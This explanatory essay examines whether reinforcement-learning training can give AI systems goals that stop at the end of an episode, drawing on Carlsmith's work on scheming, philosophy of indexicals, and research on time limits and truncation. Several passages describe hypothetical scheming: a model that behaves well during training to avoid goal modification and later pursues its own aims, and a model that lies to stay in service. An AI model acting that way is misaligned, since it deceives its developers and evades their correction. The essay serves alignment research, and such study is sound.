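# Representing "the current episode" as a prerequisite for episode-bounded goals

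## What is an episode, and what would it mean for a goal to stop at its end?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers divide the trials into limited stretches called episodes, such as one game or one conversation, and score the system on what happens within each one. This has led to the hope that a more capable system, having only ever earned reward within an episode, will have goals that concern only what happens before the episode ends, and so will have nothing to gain from long-term plotting. Whether training can produce such a goal may depend on whether the system represents the episode as having an end.

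### Policies, rewards and updates

A policy is the part of the system that chooses actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, defines it as a function from each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions. In his thermostat example, the state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on and off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. An untrained thermostat switches the heater more or less at random. Over many episodes, it learns a sensible policy, such as heating the room when it is cold.

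In a large modern system the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Learning happens through gradient updates: after a batch of episodes, the training algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would make the better-rewarded actions more probable, and applies that change. For an episode of $T$ steps, the aim of training in Lambert's account is to find the policy that achieves, on average over many runs, the highest value of

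$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first action, $r_1$ for the second, and so on, while $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come. The sum ends at step $T-1$, so nothing that happens afterwards counts toward it. But the formula is part of the training algorithm, not an input to the policy, and a policy can do well by this measure without representing $T$ at all.

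Before reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that is good at continuing text and not much else. Lambert shows the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completing an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues into executive orders and calendar trivia. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and rewards whole responses, using either a second model trained on human preferences or an automatic check on the answer. So the network has already learned a great deal about the world, including about machine learning, before it receives its first reward.

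An episode for such a model can be a single reply or a long working session. In the standard setup with human feedback, one prompt and one response are a complete episode, and developers usually set $\gamma$ to 1, which removes discounting. Training agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps, has made episodes much longer. In the setup that *Self-Credit* (2026) formalizes, the model takes a series of turns, each with written reasoning, an action and an observation, then gives a final answer and receives a single reward of 0 or 1 for the whole sequence. *T1* (2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter agent that learned to work at a computer's command line on tasks that could run past 300 tool calls.

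### Two meanings of "episode"

The word is also ambiguous. In *Scheming AIs*, a study of whether advanced systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes an intuitive concept of an episode from a causal one. An intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that developers call an episode and reward at its end. For a chess system it might be one game, and for a chatbot one conversation. Developers tend to choose units after which the environment resets, or units in which the model's actions have no obvious way to affect the next one. But calling a unit an episode does not determine what training encourages.

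The incentivized episode is the span of time over which an action's consequences can affect the training updates. Carlsmith gives the example of a training run that starts on 1 January 2023 and finishes on 1 July. No update in that run could respond to consequences that occur more than six months after an action, so the incentivized episode lasts at most six months. It may be far shorter. If a model receives its reward after ten minutes and nothing that happens later affects the weights, the incentivized episode is ten minutes long, and training would not penalize the model for ignoring everything after that.

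This definition applies only when an action's consequences come before the update and affect it. For example, a model's action produces some coins, and the update then depends on how many. If a human supervisor instead predicts how many coins the action will eventually produce and rewards the model immediately based on that prediction, Carlsmith does not extend the episode to cover the period the prediction is about. This restriction matters in practice because a company could use such predictions to train a model to pursue profit over years, with episodes that last an afternoon. The resulting goal would extend past the episode even though the rewards inside the episode favoured it.

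Carlsmith admits to having no precise technical definition of an episode, and one reader of the published text replied that the whole concept is confused and that some of Carlsmith's conclusions about how probable long-term goals are do not hold up. At least one case is also awkward. "Maximize coins over all time" might be simpler for a network to represent than "maximize coins in the next ten minutes", and the simplicity might free some capacity for finding coins. Training would then favour the longer-term goal because it earned more reward, even though no coin from after the tenth minute had ever influenced an update. The causal test can still be used to define where an episode ends, but training that does not respond to later consequences could still favour caring about them.

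The two kinds of episode coincide so often that it is easy to forget they can differ. Carlsmith uses "episode" on its own for the incentivized kind, a usage worth keeping.

### Ten minutes of coins, or coins for ever

Suppose developers train a model to collect gold coins in a simulated world. Each run lasts ten minutes, the reward is the number of coins the model holds at the end, and then the world resets. The model might learn the goal "coins in these ten minutes" or the goal "coins over all time". With either goal, it would spend its ten minutes picking up every coin in reach and would earn the same reward. Gradient updates make rewarded actions more probable, but as Carlsmith points out, that leaves open what objective, if any, the model develops.

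The two goals lead to different behavior when the model can give up coins now for more coins later. If the simulated world had a mine that took ten minutes to dig and paid out the following week, a model that wanted coins over all time might start digging. It would finish the run with no coins, and the training updates would push against whatever had led it to dig. In a world without mines, the difference may never affect the reward. Carlsmith cautiously draws a rough parallel with human evolution. Evolution has been running for a few billion years, so it cannot have selected anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion years later, yet some people try to act for the sake of the very distant future.

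In a ten-minute episode, "coins in these ten minutes" is a within-episode goal, because in practice it gives no weight to consequences after the episode ends. "Coins over all time" does give weight to those consequences, so it is a beyond-episode goal. So is "coins in the next hour", which shows that a beyond-episode goal can have a fairly short horizon. The classification depends on which consequences the goal gives weight to, not on how it is described, so a goal can stop at the end of the episode without mentioning an episode.

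A goal's time horizon affects what a model has reason to do during training. Carlsmith borrows a toy example from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which developers train a robot to go to location A, but its long-term goal is to be at location B. If it heads for B during training, the updates will change its goal. So it goes to A until the updates stop, then goes to B as often as it likes. During training it behaves identically to a robot that wanted A all along, which is why behavioural tests may fail to catch it. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as a means to later power for itself or other AIs. He put the chance of this at about 25% for a goal-directed model that was somewhat above human level, understood its situation, and was trained with ordinary methods on varied, long tasks. A model with a within-episode goal doesn't care what happens after training,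 so it lacks this motive. It could still deceive people to get something before the episode ends, and a longer episode gives it more to aim for.

### Knowing the world and knowing one's place in it

To carry out its plan, the robot must have a long-term goal and know that it is in training. This kind of knowledge is usually called situational awareness, meaning that a model knows it is a model, how its training works, and what its present circumstances are. Some definitions also include the ability to act sensibly on this knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses such a definition and mentions a simple test in which the experimenter tells the model to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. Plenty of text explains what an AI is, but to answer in German, the model has to apply that description to itself.

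Carlsmith divides the information involved into two kinds. General information is about the objective world, including how machine learning works. Self-locating information is about the model's place in that world, including which model it is, which reward signal it is learning from, and which laboratory and period it is in.

Philosophers studied this difference well before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes a puzzle from David Lewis in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. The puzzle also works for time, since a person could know the complete physical history of the universe and not know which moment in it is now.

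This sort of ignorance affects what people do. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess, until he realized the torn sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but only the belief "I am making a mess" got him to stop and rearrange the cart.

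Pre-training is well suited to supplying the kind of knowledge the gods have. Carlsmith expects capable models to absorb huge amounts of general information from text, but is less sure that next-token prediction gives a model much information about its own situation, or even much of a self-concept. In a footnote illustrating this difficulty, Carlsmith tells any language model currently predicting the footnote that it is in training at OpenAI, on a particular server, then admits to making up the details, since the model might just as well be at Google. Even if such a statement were true of one model, it would also reach models it didn't describe.

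A model can acquire the missing situational awareness in later stages of training. A personal assistant that books appointments needs information about the date, the user and the limits of its own abilities, and Carlsmith thinks advanced systems of that type will have fairly full situational awareness by default, unless developers work to prevent it. The need is less obvious for a model that only writes code.

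It helps to distinguish self-knowledge, introspection and self-location when considering a system's goals. Self-knowledge is a set of true beliefs about the system with a certain name. Introspection is direct access to one's own states, such as whether one knows the answer to a question or what one is about to do. Self-location connects beliefs about the named system to one's own conduct. Suppose a company announces that its assistant will lose reward for any answer longer than a page. An assistant with self-knowledge can state the rule if a user asks about it. If the assistant also locates itself correctly, it writes shorter answers. It could do this with very little introspection, because it only has to recognize that the rule applies to it.

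In the coin world, general knowledge would include that reinforcement learning proceeds in episodes and that developers often cap their length. Self-locating knowledge would be something like "I am in one of these episodes, it began four minutes ago, and there are six minutes left". A model could have detailed general knowledge about episodes and still collect coins without representing itself as being in one.

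In the goal "coins in these ten minutes", the word "these" is an indexical, a term whose reference depends on when it is used, so it picks out a different ten minutes in every episode. To hold this goal, a model would seem to need a concept of an episode and some sense of being inside one. Wanting coins requires much less. A model might come to want coins early in training, thousands of updates before it represents that its activity comes in ten-minute episodes, if it ever does. Can its goal stop at the end of an episode before it has any concept of an episode?

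## Does a goal have to refer to the episode in order to stop at its end?

There is a short argument that it does. A goal that stops at the end of an episode has to treat a coin collected one second before the end differently from a coin collected one second after it. The coins are alike in every other respect, so something in the goal has to mark the end, and a model can hardly have a goal that marks something it does not represent. In steps:

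1. A within-episode goal is one that in practice gives no weight to consequences after the episode ends.
2. If a goal gives weight to consequences up to a boundary and none beyond it, the boundary is part of the goal's content.
3. Nothing is part of the content of a model's goal unless the model represents it.
4. Therefore a model can have a within-episode goal only if it represents the episode.

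The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 is a definition, although its phrase "in practice" is vague. Premises 2 and 3 are substantive claims that are fairly plausible for a model that wants coins and knows the world continues after its ten-minute episode, but less plausible in other cases.

### The "now" in one of the coin goals

Number every step the model will ever take, in training and afterwards, and let $c_t$ be the number of coins it gains at step $t$. Let $E(n)$ be the set of steps that belong to the same episode as step $n$. The two coin goals are then

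$$G_{\text{episode}} = \sum_{t \in E(\text{now})} c_t \qquad\qquad G_{\text{all}} = \sum_{t} c_t$$

Suppose each episode has 600 steps. At step 240, the first sum covers steps 1 to 600. At step 700, it covers steps 601 to 1,200, because its formula depends on "now" and the value of "now" has changed. The second sum doesn't depend on "now", so it covers the same coins whenever the model uses it.

The first goal needs its indexical, "now". A goal of collecting coins in a fixed range, such as steps 601 to 1,200, would earn full reward in the second episode but give the model no reason to pick up anything in the third. The same weights have to act in every episode, and training favours whatever earns reward across all of them, so the time limit has to be relative to when the model is acting.

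Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and has correctly believed all morning that it begins at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, then gets up and goes because he has come to believe that the meeting starts *now*. Perry calls an indexical essential when replacing it with another term for the same thing ruins the explanation of what someone does. "He believed it started at noon" explains the professor's departure only if we assume he also believed that it was now noon, which brings the indexical back in.

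Perry's remedy separates the state a believer is in from what the believer thereby believes. Take all the professors who have ever been ready to say "the meeting is starting". Those down the hall walk over, those across campus swear, and those on leave smile. They are all in the same state, which makes their behaviour predictable, but they don't believe the same thing, because each has a different meeting and moment in mind. The state and the context together determine the belief. This distinction fits neural networks fairly well, since the weights are the same in every run and the run determines which ten minutes they refer to.

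The professor's case is about belief, but the prerequisite argument is about goals, so Lewis's (1979) extension of the point to desire in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* is more directly relevant. Lewis was writing during graduate admissions, and he looked forward to the evening when he would sit by the fire, glad that the job was over. He wanted to be located after the end of admissions. His gladness that evening could not be about the world being one in which admissions ended on a certain Wednesday, because he already lived in that world while he was discontented and still reading folders. Lewis called attitudes like this *de se*, meaning that their object is a property one ascribes to oneself, not a way for the whole world to be.

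Lewis also said that this requires very little change to decision theory. The theory ordinarily assigns utilities to possible worlds. Lewis assigned them to centred worlds, each a world with a designated inhabitant, and left the rest of the theory unchanged. Suppose a world $w$ contains two episodes, and the model collects 12 coins in the first and 3 in the second. The goal $G_{\text{all}}$ assigns $w$ a value of 15, whichever episode the model is in. The goal $G_{\text{episode}}$ assigns 12 to $w$ centred on the first episode and 3 to $w$ centred on the second. A function of $w$ alone cannot return both values, so $G_{\text{episode}}$ is *de se* in Lewis's sense. We can call it an episode-indexed goal, because its content refers to the episode the model is now in.

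Centring on an inhabitant as well as a time also has a practical use. Developers often run many episodes at once, so thousands of them may share the same clock time, and the "now" in the sum has to mean "in this run". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case from Perry with the same structure, in which a bear attacks one of two hikers. Both hikers believe that the bear is attacking John, but John curls up into a ball while the other hiker runs for help. Similarly, two copies of a model could agree on every fact about two simulated worlds, and each would still go after the coins in its own.

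### How much self-location the goal requires

Premise 3 seems right for episode-indexed goals. A model cannot have the goal of getting coins in *this* episode unless it can represent the episode as the one it is in. But this requires less information about its position than one might expect.

Lewis describes an insomniac who lies awake through the night of 13–14 February 1978. He knows who he is, where he is and which night it is, but at 3:49 a.m. he doesn't know what time it is. He can still wish that the night were over. Similarly, one of Lewis's two gods could want to be the god on the tallest mountain without knowing whether he is. Wanting to be somewhere requires a concept of the place and the ability to apply it to oneself, but not knowledge of where one is. So a model could want coins in this episode without knowing which episode it is in or how many steps remain, even if it needed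 a clock to collect them efficiently.

In a footnote, Carlsmith allows that a model might value something close to reward on the episode while deeply misunderstanding its situation. His admittedly silly example is a model that believes it is a giraffe. If that model wants to get as many coins as possible before a bell marks the end of the episode, its goal refers to the episode, even if it knows nothing about gradient updates and doesn't know it is a model. The goal therefore requires only a small part of situational awareness, a concept of the current stretch of activity as something with an end.

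Some philosophers doubt that there are indexical thoughts of the kind these examples seem to require. Ball, in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts?*, argues that thinkers with computational minds cannot have them, and that human minds are plausibly computational. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, restates what he meant by "essential" and still maintains that some indexicals are essential in that sense. If Ball is right, his conclusion applies to neural networks at least as clearly as to people. A network could not then have a goal with a "this" in it. It could only have a non-indexical state that, together with its current run, made it go after the coins around it. That would count against premise 3, because the surroundings would supply part of what the premise requires the model to represent.

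### Caring about an answer and not about what it causes

Carlsmith gives the plainest counterexample to premise 2. He explains that a within-episode goal, as he uses the term, need not refer to an episode or to any unit of calendar time. A model might care that its answer to a user is honest without caring at all about the answer's consequences, including those after the episode ends.

Let $h(a)$ be 1 if the answer $a$ is honest and 0 if it is not, and let the model rank possible answers by $h(a)$. This ranking has no sum over time and no $E$. It does not depend on what the answer brings about, whether next year or two minutes later in the same conversation. The goal therefore gives no weight to anything past the end of the episode, even though no part of it refers to the episode's end. So premise 2 is false as it stands.

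Whether a goal of honesty stops at the end of the episode depends on how the model cares about honesty. If it wanted as many honest answers as possible, its goal would again be a sum over time, $\sum_t h(a_t)$, and a lie today could be worth telling if it kept the model in service for another thousand honest answers. That is a beyond-episode goal with honesty in place of coins. Carlsmith's phrasing excludes it, but training might not. In an environment where lying never leads to more honest answers later, the two goals produce the same answers and earn the same reward, just as the two coin goals do in a world without mines.

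The example also does not carry over easily to coins, or to most of what developers want from an agent. In a command-line task with 300 tool calls, most of the early calls matter only for what they lead to. A model that cared about the quality of each call but not about results would have no reason to make the dull ones. Honesty can constrain how a model does such a job, but it doesn't determine which files the model should open.

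Premise 2 is most convincing for goals about results, and Carlsmith gives reasons to accept it there. He discusses a model that trains on mathematics problems and learns the goal "solve the math problem I've been given". The goal contains an indexical, "I", but has no end date. If the model gets five minutes per problem, it need not stop caring about the solution when they run out. It might even use them to write an impassioned letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, because it calculates that this gives better odds. Training would penalize the letter, which earns nothing in the episode, but nothing in the content of the goal counts against writing it. On Carlsmith's account here, goals do not have temporal limits by default, and it takes extra work to make a model indifferent to everything past some horizon. He draws a comparison with people who discount the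 future only because it is uncertain or outside their control, not because it matters less to them.

So an act can be worth doing for its own sake, and a goal about such acts stops by itself. A desired result, though, stays desirable after the episode ends unless the goal excludes later results. This difference has become more important in later writing on safety. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* puts it in moral terms, suggesting that much of the safety developers get from shaping a model's motives will come from something like virtue, or like deontology, which judges acts by rules and not only by results. On this view, the model declines opportunities to go rogue but does not necessarily share its developers' long-term aims. Its motives need not resemble human ones, as long as they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets.

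The same essay concedes a standard worry, that a model with even a few long-term aims may look for the nearest strategy that its scruples don't block. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists a related failure mode, in which a system has both sorts of desire, as the essay holds it must, and the desires about outcomes may override the honest and helpful ones in the long run. These are objections to relying on honesty for safety, and they don't affect the counterexample to premise 2. They do show that a model can continue past the end of the episode even if one of its goals stops there, because another of its goals continues.

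### People who never leave

A goal might also stay within the episode because the model has never had to consider anything outside it. Perry described a human version in a 1986 paper, *Thought without Representation*. The people of a place he calls Z-land never travel, have no contact with people elsewhere, and have no name for where they live. When one of them sees rain, she tells the people indoors "It's raining", and they close the windows. Whether she is right depends on the weather in Z-land, but no word in her sentence stands for Z-land. She doesn't need an idea of it either, because there is no other place she could have meant. Perry called Z-land an unarticulated constituent of her statement.

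A coin collector that learns from scratch in a closed simulation is in much the same position. Suppose that all its inputs come from the current run, that its memory goes blank when the run ends, and that its actions have no effect on any other run. It wants coins. The phrase "in this episode" would be as idle for it as "in Z-land" is for the people there. The sums show why its behaviour is no guide to which coin goal it has:

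$$G_{\text{all}} = G_{\text{episode}} + \sum_{t \notin E(\text{now})} c_t$$

If nothing the model can do changes the last term, that term adds the same amount to every option, so the two goals rank all available actions identically. A model with no representation of episodes and no time limit in its goal could therefore behave throughout training exactly as if it wanted only the coins in these ten minutes.

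Whether the collector's goal is a within-episode goal depends on what "in practice" means, and a dispute about Perry's paper shows why this matters. Esnaola argues that philosophers have misread Perry by treating "about" and "concerning", his two terms for how a thought relates to its subject, as exclusive. On Esnaola's reading, the unarticulated constituent is part of the truth conditions of what the speaker says, so the remark in Z-land is true only if it is raining in Z-land. By analogy, only coins in the current run would satisfy the collector's goal, even though nothing in the collector represents the run. The boundary would then be part of the goal's content without being represented, and premise 3 would be false.

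*The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* finds Perry's arguments inconclusive and proposes instead that what someone says with "It's raining" is neutral about location. Hearers look for a place because where the rain falls determines whether they get wet and whether their carrots grow. Applied to the collector, this would mean that its goal was simply coins, and that its confined circumstances kept its collecting within the episode. Premise 3 would survive, but only because the collector never had a within-episode goal.

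Carlsmith classifies a similar case in the second way. He imagines a model that learns to want gold coins over all time before it has situational awareness, perhaps because this goal does as well as the narrower one while the model isn't aware that other episodes exist. He counts the goal as beyond-episode from the start. That is reasonable if the model's goal already includes "over all time". But if the goal is only "coins", with no reference to the model itself or to a time, everything the model does in training is compatible with both the broader and the narrower goal, and there may be no fact yet about which one it has.

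### Where the comparison may fail

Perry and Lewis were writing about people, so their examples apply to trained models only by analogy. One weakness of the analogy is that a model may not have goals in the sense Lewis assumes. He takes an agent's beliefs and desires to form an orderly system, close to the one in Bayesian decision theory. Carlsmith suggests that for much of training a model may have only a tangle of local heuristics and competing impulses, which later settles into something more like explicit optimization. Asking whether such a tangle contains a "now" may make as little sense as asking whether a reflex does.

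Language models are also unlike the Z-landers because they have read about other places. They are more like Rudolf Lingens, a character Lewis borrows from Perry, who has amnesia and is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads his own biography and a detailed description of the library but, like the two gods, cannot tell from such facts alone who he is or which aisle he is in. Lewis adds that Lingens can work this out by combining what he reads with what he sees around him, since his perception already tells him something about his own position. The text of the current prompt could give a language model the same kind of information. Ignorance of other episodes is therefore a much more plausible explanation of why a goal stays bounded in a system trained from scratch in a closed simulation than in a language model.

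The most serious difference is in what the Z-landers want. Suppose engineers run a telephone line into Z-land, and a caller from beyond the mountains reports rain. The Z-landers now have a use for the word "here", but they leave their windows open. Rain mattered to them because it came in at those windows, so their concern was local before they could say it was. A model with the goal of getting coins need not have anything like the windows to keep its goal local. It may learn that other episodes contain coins too. Whether its goal would then extend to those coins depends on what its training had built, and the analogy with Z-land doesn't show that it wouldn't.

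The boundary could also move without any change to the weights. Perry mentions Rip Van Winkle, who wakes up after twenty years in the same state of belief in which he fell asleep. Because his circumstances have changed, most of what he now believes is false, including that he is a young man. A model kept within the episode only by its circumstances could go wrong in a similar way. If developers took the coin collector out of the simulation and gave it a memory that lasts from one run to the next, the state that had amounted to wanting the coins in the current run would no longer be confined to that run.

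A narrower version of the argument still holds. Suppose a model cares about results, knows that the same sort of results occur both before and after the episode ends, and can affect both. For it to want coins before the end of the episode and be indifferent to coins afterwards, its goal has to refer to that end. Because the same weights are used in every episode, the goal has to refer to it as the end of *this* episode. A model therefore has to represent the episode to have an episode-indexed goal, but some within-episode goals don't require this, since a model can care that its answer is honest without any idea of when the conversation will end. A coin goal bounded only by ignorance is an intermediate case. Learning that other episodes exist need not change the model's behaviour until it also sees a way to affect them. After that, the goal would stay within the episode only if it came to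 refer to the episode, or if it had been local all along, as the Z-landers' interest in rain was.

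## When does a learner need to know how much time is left?

A model can have an episode-indexed goal, which refers to the end of the current episode, without knowing how far away that end is. Training might still teach the model to track the time left if doing so earns more reward. Researchers worked out when it does for systems much simpler than language models, such as simulated robots and agents that move around small grids. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two reasons for stopping an episode at a fixed time. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as in a timed match. In other cases, developers want behaviour that would work indefinitely, and they reset the simulation periodically only to give the learner more varied experience.

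### Why the same position can have different values

Let $T$ be the number of steps in an episode and $R_{t+1}$ the reward for the action at time $t$. From time $t$ onwards, the agent can still earn the time-limited return

$$G_{t:T} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

The value of a state $s$ is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy $\pi$. With a time limit, this depends on the remaining time as well as the state:

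$$v_\pi(s,\, T-t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_{t:T} \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

A spot three steps from a coin is valuable when five steps are left, because the agent can still reach the coin, but worthless when only two are left. An agent without a clock receives the same input in both cases. This is called state-aliasing: the agent confuses states because it cannot observe how they differ.

Not knowing how much time is left causes particular trouble for algorithms that bootstrap, which update the estimated value of one state using the estimated value of the next. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the algorithm moves its estimate towards $r + \gamma \hat{v}(s')$ if the episode continues, but towards $r$ alone if it stops. Without a clock, both updates apply to what looks like the same state, and the estimate settles at an average that is wrong in both cases. Timeouts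 look like chance events to the agent, and their apparent probability depends on its behaviour. In an episode of $T$ steps, the chance of the episode ending from the starting state seems to be $1/T$ if the agent stays there throughout, and zero if it always leaves at once.

Pardo and colleagues' remedy is to add the remaining time to the agent's input. They call this time-awareness, a term that also covers agents that can infer the remaining time. If the time limit is fixed, an agent can do this by counting the steps since the episode began.

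### Jumping at the last moment

The simplest case in which a clock is indispensable is their Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A. At each step it can stay there for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it loses 1 on every step it spends there. With three steps and no discounting, the results are:

| When the agent jumps | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
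| Step 1 | 1, −1, −1 | −1 |
| Step 2 | 0, 1, −1 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Never | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A time-aware agent can learn to wait for two steps and jump on the third. An agent with no clock and no memory is always in state A when it has a choice, so all it can do is jump with some fixed probability $p$. Its expected return is

$$-1 \cdot p \;+\; 0 \cdot (1-p)p \;+\; 1 \cdot (1-p)^2 p \;=\; p\left((1-p)^2 - 1\right)$$

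This is never positive, because $(1-p)^2$ is never more than 1. An agent that jumps half the time loses 0.375 on average, and the best choice is $p = 0$, which means staying put and earning nothing. Pardo and colleagues state that staying put is the best policy for such an agent whenever $T$ is greater than 1. A small exception is $T = 2$, where jumping with probability ½ earns ¼ on average.

In the Queue of Cars, the best action in a given position also depends on how much time is left. The agent drives a car stuck behind slow traffic, nine slots from its exit, and earns a reward only if it gets there. Staying in the queue gives it a 50% chance of moving up a slot. Overtaking gives it an 80% chance, with a 10% risk of a collision that ends the episode. If the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, it should overtake. With two steps left, it does slightly better by waiting first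 and overtaking only if the queue hasn't moved, which succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking immediately. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on the full problem with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Agents with a clock learned to adjust their risk-taking to the time and distance left, while agents without one learned fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves that differed between training runs.

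In the Two-Goal Gridworld, the agent starts in a random cell and has three steps to reach a corner worth 50 or another worth 20, losing 1 for each move. It should head for the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stay still. This policy doesn't require a clock, because the starting cell determines whether to set off. Yet an agent that learned by bootstrapping without a clock set off from every cell, including those too far from either goal. Bootstrapping had spread the value of the goals to cells out of reach. By Pardo and colleagues' formula, counting only the larger goal, a cell four moves away gets a value of about 12, although its true value is 0. Methods that learn from complete returns avoid this error, but they would still fail the Last Moment problem. So a learning algorithm may need the remaining time as an input to estimate values correctly, even when the final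 policy doesn't need it.

### The robot that dives for the line

Pardo and colleagues also compared PPO with and without a clock on 19 standard control tasks, in which simulated bodies learn skills such as balancing, reaching and walking. Most episodes lasted 1,000 steps. The clock significantly improved performance on several tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two versions often performed about equally at first, but then the agents without a clock stopped improving. A better walker stays upright for longer, so more of its episodes reach the time limit and produce conflicting corrections. With no discounting, the agents without a clock often did far worse.

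In one task, a one-legged robot called Hopper earns reward for moving forward. With 300-step episodes, the time-aware version learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". It would have fallen if the simulation had continued. The version that wasn't given the remaining time never learned to dive. When its rewards were undiscounted, it learned to stay in place and collect a bonus for not falling over.

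Agents without a clock often still do reasonably well, and Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. The time limit may be so long that the agent hardly ever reaches it. Something the agent can observe, such as how far it has travelled, may indicate the time, or the agent may never visit the same state at two different times. A small discount factor also makes the lack of a clock less harmful, because distant rewards then hardly matter.

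Training therefore pushes a model to track the remaining time only where the best action depends on that time and the input doesn't already show it. In a coin world where the model can only pick up nearby coins, it should reach for the next coin whether it has nine minutes left or one. If the world also had a mine that took two minutes to dig, digging would make sense with five minutes left but not with one, so a model that tracked the time would earn more reward.

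But a model can track the remaining time and still care about what comes after. A model that wanted coins over all time would also need to know whether it could finish digging before the reset. When the simulation is about to stop, an agent that wanted to cover as much ground as possible over all time would have just as much reason to make Hopper's dive, even though giving up balance for a little more distance looks like indifference. The robot in Carlsmith's example, which goes to A until training stops and then to B, needs some sense of when training stops because it cares about what happens afterwards.

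### Telling the learner that a timeout is not an ending

The dive is a defect if developers want a robot that keeps moving. They could train it without time limits, but short runs from varied starting points are often more efficient. Partial-episode bootstrapping lets them keep the short runs. When an episode stops because the robot has fallen, the algorithm uses the final reward alone. When it stops because time has run out, the algorithm adds the estimated value of the robot's last state, as if the run had continued:

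$$\text{value of } s \;=\; \overline{G_{t:T}} \;+\; \gamma^{T-t} \times \overline{v_\pi(S_T)}$$

The bars mark averages over runs that are in state $s$ at time $t$. The first term is what the agent earns before the timeout, and the second is what it could expect to earn later. With this change, the gridworld agent always goes for the corner worth 50, which is the right policy if time is unlimited. Hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours, even though its training episodes lasted only a few hundred steps (Pardo and colleagues give 200 in their introduction and 300 in their account of the experiment). In another task, an agent learned to push a cube to a series of targets, though it trained on 50-step episodes that were usually just long enough to reach one. In 1,000-step tests, it reached far more targets than an agent trained with standard PPO.

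This distinction is now routine. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement-learning environments, separates termination, when an episode ends because the agent has reached a certain state, from truncation, when time runs out. In its motor-racing example, termination after a set number of laps means the agent should optimize for exactly that number, while truncation encourages it to act as if it would keep racing. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits, but not at true endings, as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

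This complicates the hope that short episodes will produce short-sighted systems. No consequence from after the timeout reached Hopper's updates, only the algorithm's prediction of later reward, so on Carlsmith's definition the incentivized episode was no longer than the training run. The robot still learned to give up the final lunge and stay upright for later steps that its training episodes did not include. This falls short of a long-term goal, since a robot that hops well at each moment will keep hopping without any plan. But it does show that how far ahead the trained behaviour works depends on how the algorithm treats the time after the cut-off, as well as on the episode's length.

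### When a language model runs out of room

For a language model, the time limit is usually a maximum number of tokens. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. If the working reaches the limit, the software cuts it off, and the automatic checker has no final answer to mark. Developers then have to decide how training should treat the truncated response.

The simplest choice is to score it as wrong. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models for mathematics and code, shows what this rewards. For each problem, the expected score is

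$$\text{probability of finishing} \times \text{accuracy when finished}$$

so a model can improve by reasoning better or by finishing more often. Suppose it finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, for a score of 42%. If it hurries, finishes 90% and gets only 60% of those right, its score rises to 54%. Something similar happened in the Skywork training. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, roughly 40% of responses were truncated at first. Over the first 100 training steps the overall score rose, mainly because fewer answers ran over, while accuracy on finished answers fell sharply.

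*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a way to pause responses at a similar length without penalizing them. The algorithm updates the model on the unfinished part, assuming that the value just past the cut equals the value just before it. The response then continues in the next round, up to about 24,000 tokens. This is the closest counterpart to partial-episode bootstrapping in language-model training, although its purpose is to save computing time, and a response that never reaches an answer still receives no reward.

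A model can finish more often without tracking how many tokens remain, by writing less. After training at the 8,000-token limit, a Skywork mathematics model was about as accurate as its starting model when both had 32,000 tokens, but its answers averaged 5,400 tokens instead of 12,500. This could reflect either a general habit of brevity or a rough sense of where the cut used to come, with the model counting towards it. *PAEC* (2026) reports the same kind of adaptation from a lower initial truncation rate, with about a tenth of responses truncated at first and far fewer later.

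Many developers object that giving truncated responses a zero punishes sound reasoning merely for being long. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tried masking, which removes truncated responses from the update. This raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 30% to 36%. The paper later added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. With that penalty, the best time to stop depends directly on how much the model has already written.

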